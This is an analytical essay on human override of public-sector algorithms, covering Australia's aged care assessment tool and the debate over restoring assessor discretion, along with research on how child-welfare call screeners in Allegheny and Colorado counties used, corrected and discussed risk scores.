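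Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises a technical objection to the tool, which combines 11 measures that researchers have validated separately. Their error rates compound when an assessor uses them together. For example, if each measure were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 57% of people. The share of people classified wrongly could be much smaller than 43%, since many errors would be too slight to change anyone's funding class and some would cancel out. But validating each measure separately does not show that the classification they produce together is valid.

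The department contracts out the assessments. In December 2024 it awarded five-year contracts for them worth A$1.5 billion, as the Australian National Audit Office notes. Assessors therefore answer to the contractors, while the department runs the algorithm. This makes the person who notices a bad result less likely to know anyone who could correct the rule behind it.

### How the override disappeared

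Assessors had reason to expect that they could override the IAT. The department began building prototypes of the tool in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors used it on actors playing older people and could override the result. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department, in early guidance, promised assessors the same power in the finished system.

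Officials told the Senate committee that the decision to remove the override was "made by government" in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* (SAH is Support at Home) dates the department's explicit ban to some time between May and November 2025. If both accounts are right, the ban came about a year or more after the decision. Liao adds that the government did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

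Greg Pugh, a first assistant secretary in the department, gave the reasons. Under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, assessors had wide discretion, and "people with similar clinical needs" could receive very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of the packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also argued that some people had received more funding than they needed, which contributed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

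The unspent money is weaker evidence than the regional figures. A person may leave funds unspent because the assessor was too generous, because no provider is available nearby, or because they are saving for when they need more help. Some jurisdictions may have older or sicker populations, but need would have to vary a great deal to explain a regional difference between 20% and 60%.

When complaints about the results reached the national press in early 2026, a department spokesperson responded that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The Medical Republic took this as blaming the assessors. The statement was milder than that, but it did imply that the remedy was better answers. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that an assessor's input might be right and the output still "entirely wrong". If the rules handle accurate answers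 badly, an assessor can't fix the result by answering more carefully. The assessor could slant an answer to get a better result, much as some Allegheny screeners held back on allegations. That would bring back the discretion that the government wanted to remove, and nobody could check how it was used.

### Reviews, inquiries and a bill in 2026

The main remedy for a wrong classification is an internal review, which the older person has to request. Officials gave the first figures on these reviews, probably at a hearing on Support at Home in Canberra on 1 April 2026, which is listed on Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* page. They had registered about 800 requests since 1 November 2025 and finalised 181, and 24 people had received a different decision. They could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

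Liao gives a later total of 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

The department changed the decision in 22% of all the requests it finalised. Leaving out withdrawn and invalid requests, and the 65 with no stated outcome, it changed 132 of 224, or 59%. That rate is high, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm errs, because people are more likely to ask for a review when something has gone wrong. The figures also do not separate corrected answers from disagreements with the algorithm. Requests were rare. The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if that pace continued,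 fewer than 1% of people asked for a review.

In mid-April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (22 April 2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme.

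In March the aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the IAT, saying it was "doing a good job". But on 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The disease can take away people's ability to move, swallow and breathe within a few years, so an assessment based only on their current condition is soon out of date. Other people who decline quickly still depend on the algorithm.

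Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let a qualified assessor vary the algorithm's output when clinical judgement showed it to be wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed after 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm had got it wrong could be reassessed. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill had passed the Senate by early July, with only the governing Labor Party against it.

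On the day of the vote, Rae promised that the government would create its own mechanism. A delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor (the secretary of the department), who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to matter for only a "small number of people". The government had already made a smaller change that let delegates return a completed assessment to the assessor if they found errors in it, but this doesn't help when correct answers produce a wrong result.

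The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the escalation plan "a sensible approach", but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked how a person could appeal. Ruston objected that the minister's mechanism might or might not appear in a few months, while the bill would put the override into law at once.

The Ombudsman's investigation, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) sets out the main findings. The public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was to provide plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and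 to publish business rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, twenty days before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the results.

The department and the Ombudsman also disagreed about testing. Evidence at a Senate hearing had indicated that nobody trialled the algorithm before the launch. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023, and said that the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. These statements are compatible, because a department can test a questionnaire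 thoroughly without testing what happens when its final score becomes binding. In the 2022 trial, assessors could still correct a bad result, so even a successful trial would have provided little evidence about a system in which they could not.

The Ombudsman did not examine whether the classifications were clinically correct or how many people had received a wrong one. The report therefore supports criticism of how the department ran and explained the system, but does not show how accurate the algorithm is. Its main recommendation was a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it and referred to its narrower escalation process.

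In late November a Senate committee joined the Ombudsman. Its interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm, according to a short summary, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early.

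At the start of December 2026, assessors still had no override. Ruston's bill had passed the Senate but not become law. Liao says the government has already added the escalation pathway, but in October the government expected its review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

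### Equal treatment, cost and the wrong result

The government's best argument for limiting overrides is equal treatment, because an algorithm at least applies the same rules to everyone. Older people do not choose their assessor, and it is unfair if a more generous one in the next town would have given them twice the help. Discretion can also favour people whose families know how to argue. In the early years of Dutch student grants, officials' personal judgement harmed some people.

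The Australian system does not yet deliver this equality. The department did not reassess people who moved from the old packages to Support at Home, because that was "not practical". Their level of support still reflects an assessor's discretion, while the algorithm classified others in the programme. As a result, two people with the same needs can receive different help, though this should become less common as new people enter.

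A deeper problem is that the algorithm gives people the same funding when their answers match, even if the questions miss an important difference in their needs, such as how fast a disease is progressing. Removing discretion reduces the variation between assessors, but it also means that every assessor in the country will make the same mistake and none of them can correct it.

Rae also objected that Ruston's bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan calls both claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people, because correcting a few classifications should not cost billions. A cost that high would mean either that assessors would use the override far more often than they should, or that many more people need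 a higher classification than the minister has acknowledged. A trial of the override in a few regions could help to show which is true.

But funding is limited, and a government is entitled to decide how much to spend on home care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission to the Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), accepts that the IAT was meant to make assessments consistent, but argues that many of the programme's features also ration access and limit spending. If rationing is one of the purposes, assessors' clinical judgement is poorly suited to it, because they look at what one person needs and do not see the budget. That helps explain why a government would want to take the decision away from them. It is also a reason to say openly that a classification reflects what the government will pay as well as what the person needs.

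Agencies have options between free discretion and a complete ban. Allegheny uses a default that a supervisor can lift with a written reason, an arrangement that would preserve most of the consistency the Australian department wants. The Ombudsman's proposal would similarly allow a substitute decision only on stated grounds. The department could publish override rates by region, and if one jurisdiction again put 60% of people at the highest level, it would see this and could ask why. But Allegheny also shows that assessors may stop using the override power if they think their managers want a low number.

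Allowing overrides would also produce information that a ban suppresses, because each override would leave a record of the tool's result and of what a trained person thought instead. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result, and one likely reason is that delegates had no formal way to do so. Override records would help the department find faults in the rules, but someone would still have to change them because, as Yesil notes, a power to override does not repair the software.

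### Whether a later review can do the same work

A review has some advantages over an override, and is worth having even where assessors can override the tool. The reviewer does not meet the older person face to face, and may find it easier to refuse. A small team that handles all the disputed cases can apply one standard to them and will notice if the same fault keeps coming up.

Review has a serious weakness as a replacement for an override because the older person has to request it. Somebody who is frail, confused or living alone may not know that the classification is wrong, or may not have the energy to contest it. The assessor knows, or at least suspects, that it is wrong and has the evidence fresh in mind. The Inspector-General similarly argues that the aged care complaints process puts an undue burden on vulnerable people and acts only after harm has occurred. The low rate of requests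 for review is therefore not very reassuring, and neither are the 215 withdrawals, since some of those people may have given up.

Reviews also take time, whereas an assessor who could override the tool would correct the result on the day. The wait for a review comes on top of the wait for an assessment. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. By early June the department had not finalised 383 of the 989 requests for review. A person with a stable condition can probably manage until the answer comes, but if someone is getting worse every month, the corrected classification may already be too low when it arrives.

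A review that only checks the answers and reruns the same algorithm will find typing errors and misunderstandings but reproduce any fault in the rules. A review can substitute for an override only if the reviewer has the authority to depart from the algorithm.

The escalation pathway would meet some of these objections. The delegate would start it, so the older person would not have to, and the System Governor would have discretion over the outcome. But the decision would move from someone close to the case to the System Governor, who heads a large department, and the arrangement can work only while the numbers stay small. If delegates escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the System Governor would have 2,000 cases to decide, about twice the total number of review requests in the system's first seven months.

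## Whether workers' judgement makes decisions better

The argument for letting front-line staff override a tool assumes that they can tell when it is wrong. If they can, an agency that forbids overrides loses a useful check. But if they mostly replace the tool's mistakes with their own inconsistency and bias, a government that wants equal treatment has good reason to limit overrides.

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from child-welfare screening in the United States. It is hard to interpret because in most cases nobody knows what the right decision was. When staff screen out a report, no investigator visits the family, so the agency never learns what a visit would have found. Researchers have to judge decisions by other outcomes, such as whether investigators offered the family services, a judge removed the child, or a hospital treated the child for an injury. A decision can look good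 by one of these measures and poor by another.

### A fault in the Allegheny scores

For much of the AFST's first two and a half years, a software fault gave call screeners the wrong score for many families. The tool searched the county's databases for each family while the screener waited. Some of these searches wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a parent with several earlier child-welfare cases as having none.

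The fault created a natural experiment, allowing researchers to make a comparison they could not ethically have set up on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff were free to decide. For each referral, they compared the score shown to the screener with the score the same model produced from corrected data. The two matched in only 22% of referrals. The displayed score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though only about one in ten was wrong by more than five points. Some mismatches had causes other than the fault, such as a change in who was the alleged perpetrator as the case developed.

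At that time a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the case out. Because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the flag appeared without it. Staff screened in these referrals at about the same rate as the correctly flagged ones. If they had been following the display, they would have screened out many more of the unflagged referrals.

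*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier analysis by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), shows most clearly how far staff departed from wrong scores. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second. Investigators never see the score, so they cannot have been copying it.

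Staff therefore did not follow the tool blindly, but it is less certain that they were detecting errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault. They still had the caller's account and could open the family's records, which showed the earlier cases correctly. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. They could have reached a sound decision by doing their ordinary work, without suspecting that the number was wrong.

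The fault was also not random, which complicates the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues found that among referrals with the same corrected score, the odds of a screen-in were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low. If staff had only been correcting for the missing points, the odds would have been equal. Something else about these families probably worried staff, and the investigators' decisions suggest they were right.

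The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff screened in these referrals slightly more often than comparable ones with correct scores, but investigators offered services about as often, so the extra investigations may have been justified. The mandatory flag appeared wrongly in 41 referrals. Staff seem to have followed it, and those investigations led to services less often, but 41 cases are too few to be sure. This would fit what supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues about the pressure to accept a high-risk default.

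### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Critics of discretion worry about prejudice as well as error. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, tested the concern about prejudice with records from the AFST's first two years, which covered 39,429 children. They estimated that if the score had decided every case, the screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

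Several members of the team also worked on the Kawakami study, and they used interviews with county staff to explain the result. Workers looked at the whole referral and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations, which together narrowed the racial gap.

Fogliato and colleagues did a similar calculation and got a similar result. If the tool had decided alone, at the same overall rate, it would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals. Staff using the tool screened in 62% and 53%. Before they had the tool, they screened in 68% and 59%, also a nine-point gap. On these figures, the workers offset the disparity that full automation would have added, but the tool did not help them reduce the gap that already existed.

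Allegheny's leaders say they never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap is what would result from a policy that nobody has adopted. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better. If Black children in the county were more often in danger, equal screen-in rates would leave some of them without help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the AFST predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did. They argue that workers were trying to judge something else, which is plausible given the dispute over the two-year target.

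The score fault makes the racial comparison even harder. Lingwei Cheng (not Hao-Fei Cheng, who led the study of racial gaps) and Chouldechova found that staff screened in Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than white children with the same displayed score. This apparent bias almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for the fault, because white children's displayed scores were more likely to be too high. They caution that historical records can reflect racial bias, and that adjusting for biased records would understate the effect of race.

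### Who picks up the phone

Cheng and Chouldechova mainly asked whether experienced screeners use the score differently. They examined 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 and divided the 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the launch, and the other 49 worked on a temporary or occasional basis.

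Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Each extra point raised the chance of a screen-in by about 1.1 percentage points when a junior screener handled the referral, and by 0.8 points when a senior one did. The two groups differed more in how readily they called for an investigation. At a displayed score of 13, junior screeners were about six percentage points less likely than senior ones to screen in a referral, even when the allegations and the family were similar.

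So a family's chance of an investigation depended partly on who answered the call, the kind of inequality the Australian government wanted to remove from aged care. The study cannot show which group was right, because it measured patterns in decisions, not their quality. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and the data may not capture that complexity.

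Stanford University researchers, whom the county commissioned to evaluate the AFST, found no evidence that individual screeners became more consistent after its launch, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). But they had only 11 screeners to compare, so they would have missed anything but a very large change.

Experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. This is somewhat reassuring, because Fogliato and colleagues had wondered whether people who had never worked without a score would depend on it more. But the junior screeners in this study worked in the same office as colleagues who remembered how decisions were made before the score was introduced, and screeners without such colleagues might do worse.

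### The evidence in favour of the tools

Staff may still make better decisions with a tool than without one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) studied racial gaps before and after the AFST's launch, using referrals that the tool did not affect as a comparison. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), they found that the gap between Black and white screen-in rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among children whose cases staff had screened in, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

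These results seem to conflict with the unchanged nine-point gap that Fogliato and colleagues found. The studies used different methods and probably different periods. The period Fogliato's team studied ended in December 2017, when the fault was still distorting scores. The county illustrates the later results with data from July 2019 to December 2020, by which time it had repaired the fault and replaced the model. The tool may have worked better by then.

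The most persuasive evidence for such tools is a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Larimer County, Colorado. A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from other changes at the agency more cleanly than a comparison of two periods can. Grimon and Mills also measured injuries recorded by hospitals. An agency decides which families to investigate and influences removals, but it does not decide whether a child arrives at hospital with an injury. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, summarise the result as more accurate intervention and fewer injuries. According to the Allegheny department, the trial also found that the tool cut racial gaps by 50% in screen-ins and by 56% in hospital stays for injuries.

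That is a strong reason to give workers a good tool. It does not justify taking the decision away from them, because the tool in Larimer County supported the staff who screened calls rather than replacing them.

Some of the researchers have ties to the tools. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein were among the AFST's developers and helped write its Version 2 methodology report for Allegheny County DHS. They therefore have a stake in the findings on racial gaps, as does the county, whose summary presents those findings. Chouldechova, whose work is more favourable to staff discretion, had earlier published a study of the AFST with Vaithianathan and another developer. The methodology report does not list Grimon or Mills. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and developers often understand the data best, but a result is more convincing when someone without a stake has reproduced it. The Stanford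 team found that gaps between Black and white children in case openings narrowed after the launch, which supports part of what Rittenhouse and colleagues reported.

### Two newer field studies

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Teams of up to four people discussed up to four referrals in each hour-long meeting. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data consisted of about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each linking one child to one referral.

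The effects were modest. Teams with access to the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals, and sent more of the families they did screen in to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Their decisions on high-risk referrals did not change. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it. They see a dilemma for agencies, because a score that staff are free to ignore can change little, and making it affect decisions may require a rule.

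The study is less solid than the 6,845 observations in its main regressions suggest. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, so the meetings probably differed in more than access to the score. With all controls included, the additional drop in screen-ins for low-risk referrals was about seven percentage points and only weakly significant. Still, the modest conclusion is easier to believe because one of the two researchers builds such tools and had good reason to hope for a larger effect.

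The AFST's designers supplied another tool to Douglas County, Colorado, and the state contracted with Cornell University to run a randomised trial. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported in 2023 that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. Staff acted similarly during the Allegheny fault, giving the score less weight when the call or the records provided more information. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Fitzpatrick and colleagues also estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%. That saving is useful to a busy hotline, but neither finding shows whether children were safer.

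### The call and the records

These results are compatible because workers and models use different information. A screener can question the caller and learn things that are not in the data, such as a custody dispute. The model that Haim and Vaithianathan studied does not use the current allegation, so a team that hears of a serious new danger must be able to override a low score.

The model can combine hundreds of old records in the time a screener needs to read a few. Researchers in California compared such a model with a checklist that workers fill in by hand. Among the 7% of children with the highest risk ratings under each method, about 75% of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50% of the checklist's group. Putnam-Hornstein led that study too, and its use of foster care as the test favours a model built to predict the child-welfare system's own decisions.

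Workers can miss important information when they judge reports without checking the records. During a staffing crisis in late 2017, Allegheny screeners had too many calls to handle, so they began sorting reports into three piles by how serious they seemed, before completing the usual review or running the AFST. Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that some reports in the "likely not serious" pile received a high-risk score a week or two later. Those scores do not prove that the children were in danger, but the screeners had set the reports aside before looking at evidence that might have changed their minds.

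Both sides may also be right in the dispute over teenagers who miss school. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff screened in only 61% of referrals with a mandatory flag. The county says this was because many of the children were older and the allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. To test the scores, the developers linked them to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. For children with a high-risk referral, the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.7 times those of other referred children, and the ratio for suicide-related visits was about the same.

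This check is helpful but imperfect. The association was weaker for Black children, with a ratio of 1.4 for injuries compared with 1.9 for other children. The developers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and expected no association. They found no clear association overall, but non-Black children with a high-risk referral had 1.7 times the odds of a hospital visit for cancer. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect which families use the hospital rather than how much danger the children face.

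Even if the score correctly identifies a troubled 15-year-old, an investigation for abuse may be the wrong response. The county suggested diverting such teenagers from the child-welfare system to services that would suit them better. On that view, the screeners were right to doubt that the risk called for an investigation, even though the model had assessed the risk correctly.

### Correcting a case and repairing a model

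Screeners made good decisions in many of the cases that the fault affected, but the model stayed broken until 1 February 2019. Their decisions may have helped to hide the fault by giving managers less reason to suspect the scores.

Fogliato and colleagues write that the county discovered the fault but not how, and neither they nor Cheng and Chouldechova credit a front-line worker. In April 2019 the county published a list of technical lessons that does not name the fault but describes problems that could have caused it. Some parts of the program searched the tables of finished records when the details of a new call were still in temporary tables, so a search could easily return zero. The original design also had about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, so analysts who found one mistake had to trace and correct every copy. The county admitted that its first quality checks were inadequate.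 It had relied on analysts to notice strange data by hand, and was building an automatic alert.

A screener could hardly have diagnosed any of this, because the display showed a score but none of the data behind it. A screener who read about three earlier cases in the family's file and then saw a score of 12 could not have known that the model had counted none of them. Fogliato and colleagues think workers might have caught the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records, which would have made their decisions worse.

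Workers' requests for changes need testing as well. The county left the current allegation out of the first model because it thought screeners could weigh that themselves. It later "yielded" to their request to include it, explaining that the change increased screeners' confidence in the score. This may be a good reason, since staff are unlikely to use a score they distrust, but it doesn't show that the new version predicts harm more accurately.

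The decision to stop predicting re-referrals had better support. Screeners felt that many calls with high re-referral scores did not deserve an investigation, including some about families who were in custody disputes or had drawn repeated calls about the same issue. The developers then compared the scores with hospital records of injuries and found that the re-referral model added nothing useful to the removal model. The screeners had recognised a kind of family that the tool misjudged, and the hospital data helped show that the prediction target was the problem.

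## What happens to discussion among colleagues

A call screener who sees a strange score has to work out whether it is wrong or reflects something the screener missed. One case is poor evidence, but colleagues have seen others. If the score looks too high for a family whose father is in jail, and two colleagues remember similar cases, the tool may well be counting absent parents. If nobody else has seen this happen, a mistake in that family's file is more likely.

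Talking with colleagues also lets a worker test a doubt before acting on it. A colleague may point out an old injury report that the screener overlooked, or may agree that the score makes no sense. Either response improves the recommendation. But talk can also spread mistakes, especially in an office where nobody knows how the tool works.

### How Allegheny staff worked out the score

The official procedure in Allegheny assigns each referral to one call screener and one supervisor, but Kawakami and colleagues found that staff often discussed scores with whoever was nearby. Their office was open-plan, and one screener said, "we're sitting on each other's laps". A supervisor described brief conversations about cases where the score was 19 but nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it.

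Staff remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone explaining which data it used or how it weighed them. One screener compared relying on the tool to religious faith. Another asked the researchers how it worked, hoping they could answer questions that had gone unanswered for years.

So staff taught themselves how the tool behaved. Screeners would read up on a family's history and guess the score before running the tool. Screeners and supervisors also ran it on slightly different versions of the same referral. A worker might leave out one relative, note the score, then put the relative back and run the tool again to see how much that person's records mattered. Staff could make only small changes, because the tool uses saved records and larger changes would have made the file inaccurate. Repeated runs could also leave staff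 more confused, as when one supervisor ran the tool several times without any apparent change to the inputs and saw the score go from 14 to 7.

Staff came to believe that four things pushed scores up. Kawakami and colleagues compared these beliefs with the published description of the model:

| What staff thought raised the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Earlier referrals did raise it |
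| A family's contact with public services | Substance-abuse records raised it slightly and records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly. Welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| More people on the report | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims | Infants, toddlers and preschool children counted for more than teenagers |

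Staff did well for people who were guessing, but their errors mattered because they used these beliefs to judge whether a score was too high. The model had stopped using welfare records about three years earlier, but one supervisor thought that receiving public assistance helped raise scores. Someone who believes that may discount a high score for a poor family.

Staff also noticed a weakness in the model, which did not take account of what kind of relationship an adult had with the child. One screener described a mother with no child-welfare history whose case was automatically screened in once the father was on the report, because he had children with other women who had long histories. A screener might know that a father had not seen his son for 12 years, but the tool would still count the father's records.

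### Everyday algorithm auditing

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave this kind of activity its name. In an everyday audit, people find and investigate an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it. Researchers or the developers plan the tests in a formal audit, and they can miss problems that appear only in real use or that they lack the experience to recognise.

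An everyday audit typically starts when someone notices something odd and tells others, who suggest and test explanations. Ideally, someone fixes the problem. In 2020, for example, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a colleague with darker skin, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Thousands of people joined in. Some tried photographs of two politicians, one white and one Black, and swapped the colours of their ties to check whether the software was selecting for red. Twitter responded that it would rely less on the cropping model.

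Kawakami and colleagues saw Allegheny's staff do much the same on a smaller scale. A screener puzzled by a score of 19 could ask a colleague, suspect that the father's records had raised it, and rerun the tool without him, but the staff could not fix the problem.

Shen and colleagues think everyday audits may work best when users can talk to each other, but two of their cases show that the most widely shared suspicions are not always the best supported. Small-business owners used forums on the review site Yelp to discuss whether it hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to many lawsuits and a lot of publicity, but the suits failed and nobody proved the bias. Booking.com users, who had no way to talk to each other on the site, complained correctly that a hotel given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. Their complaint attracted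 little attention, though the company eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

Discussion among colleagues can make a complaint about a tool more forceful, but to make it more accurate, staff need some way to check their explanations against what the tool does.

### Secrecy and steering the score

Allegheny kept the details of its model from staff to prevent manipulation. A screener who knew the weights could choose which allegation types or people to list on a report, and so push a family's score above the threshold for a default or keep it below, while appearing to follow the tool. The supervisor would then see a score that seemed to support the screener's opinion but partly repeated it, so the score would not be useful as a second view.

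Withholding the details of the tool from staff probably prevented less manipulation than the county hoped. A worker who left out a relative and saw the score fall would learn one way to lower it, and a determined employee could read the county's public documentation. Kawakami and colleagues say it is unclear whether the secrecy worked. It also made staff distrust the tool and rely on guesses when they used it.

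The county could have been more open without giving up much protection against manipulation. Most of the model's inputs come from administrative records that a screener cannot easily alter, so explaining those would create little risk. Staff fill in only a few fields, and the county could log every run to show whether someone removed a father from a referral just before the final score. One screener asked only to see roughly the top three factors behind each score. Showing them would have settled many of the arguments in the office, but it would also have let a dishonest worker see which entry to change.

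Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies encourage open, critical discussion of such tools and explain how they work, so that staff do not simply pass on misleading theories. The explanation matters because staff will talk about a score they have to use even if no one has explained it.

### Why critical discussion declined

By the time of the fieldwork, staff said they discussed the AFST critically with colleagues less often than they used to. They still talked about puzzling scores, so the decline was probably in criticism of the tool rather than in conversation about cases.

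Staff linked the decline to their experience of giving feedback. Some had received replies they found dismissive and no longer believed their comments could improve the tool. They also said they had become used to the tool and thought managers might look down on disagreement. This explanation is plausible, because discussing a fault takes time and, if nobody is going to repair it, helps only with the current case.

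The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the guessing and testing, some of which the researchers watched. They report the decline in a sentence or two and quote nobody describing it. They added questions about how workers discuss scores with each other only after their first visit, and three of the nine screeners never answered those questions.

Critical discussion could also have declined for several other reasons, most obviously habit. After five years, people know roughly which families will score high, and they have little reason to repeat complaints that everyone has heard many times. The county had also repaired the fault that distorted many of the early scores, so staff may have had fewer strange scores to discuss.

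Staff turnover may have contributed. Four of the nine screeners and one of the four supervisors had never done their current job without the AFST. Newcomers may take for granted a tool that longer-serving colleagues remember arguing about. If some of the early critics left, there would have been less discussion even if nobody had changed their mind. But four screeners and all four supervisors had been in their jobs for at least five years, and turnover can hardly explain why they would talk less.

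Workload could also matter, since a screener with calls waiting has little time to discuss a score that will not change the decision. Kawakami and colleagues give no figures on whether workload increased between 2016 and 2021. The pandemic may also have kept colleagues apart for some of that time.

Greater acceptance of the tool is a less convincing explanation. A few workers had come to value it, and one screener thought that decisions had become more consistent. But most remained sceptical and gave the researchers a long list of criticisms. This is consistent with the workers' own explanation, that criticism seemed pointless. It is almost as consistent with habit, because workers may repeat old complaints to a visiting researcher who has not heard them.

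### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The county filmed 52 meetings during its randomised trial, soon after it introduced the tool. Eleven recordings did not save properly, and the other 41 covered 207 referrals. Only some teams had access to the score.

The county decides which reports to investigate in "RED teams", short for read, evaluate and direct. A team looks at the family's history, reads the new report and then discusses what to do, aiming for consensus. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, but some referrals took one minute and others 40. Teams with the tool had instructions to open the score only after this first discussion and to consider it before making a final decision. The score has the same range and prediction target as Allegheny's.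 At the time, a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance.

When the score matched the team's view, someone remarked on it and the team went on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score it agreed with. Scores in the middle of the range were little help. One team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, found an 8 and was still unsure. A member of another team called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the removal rate at each score, which could have made the middle scores more informative, but nobody discussed it.

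When team members disagreed with the score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool rather than in their own reasoning. They said it gave too much weight to the past, so a family with many old reports would score high and a family in a new crisis would score low. They suspected that it overweighted some risk factors, such as a parent's drinking. It also lacked context, such as which parent the child slept with or whether the family was already seeing a social worker. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19, explaining that the worrying records were old and the agency had already investigated them.

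These teams also played games in which they guessed the score. In one, a caseworker guessed 8, heard that the score was 15 and asked whether the family had much history. After learning that it did not, the caseworker decided to "stick with 8".

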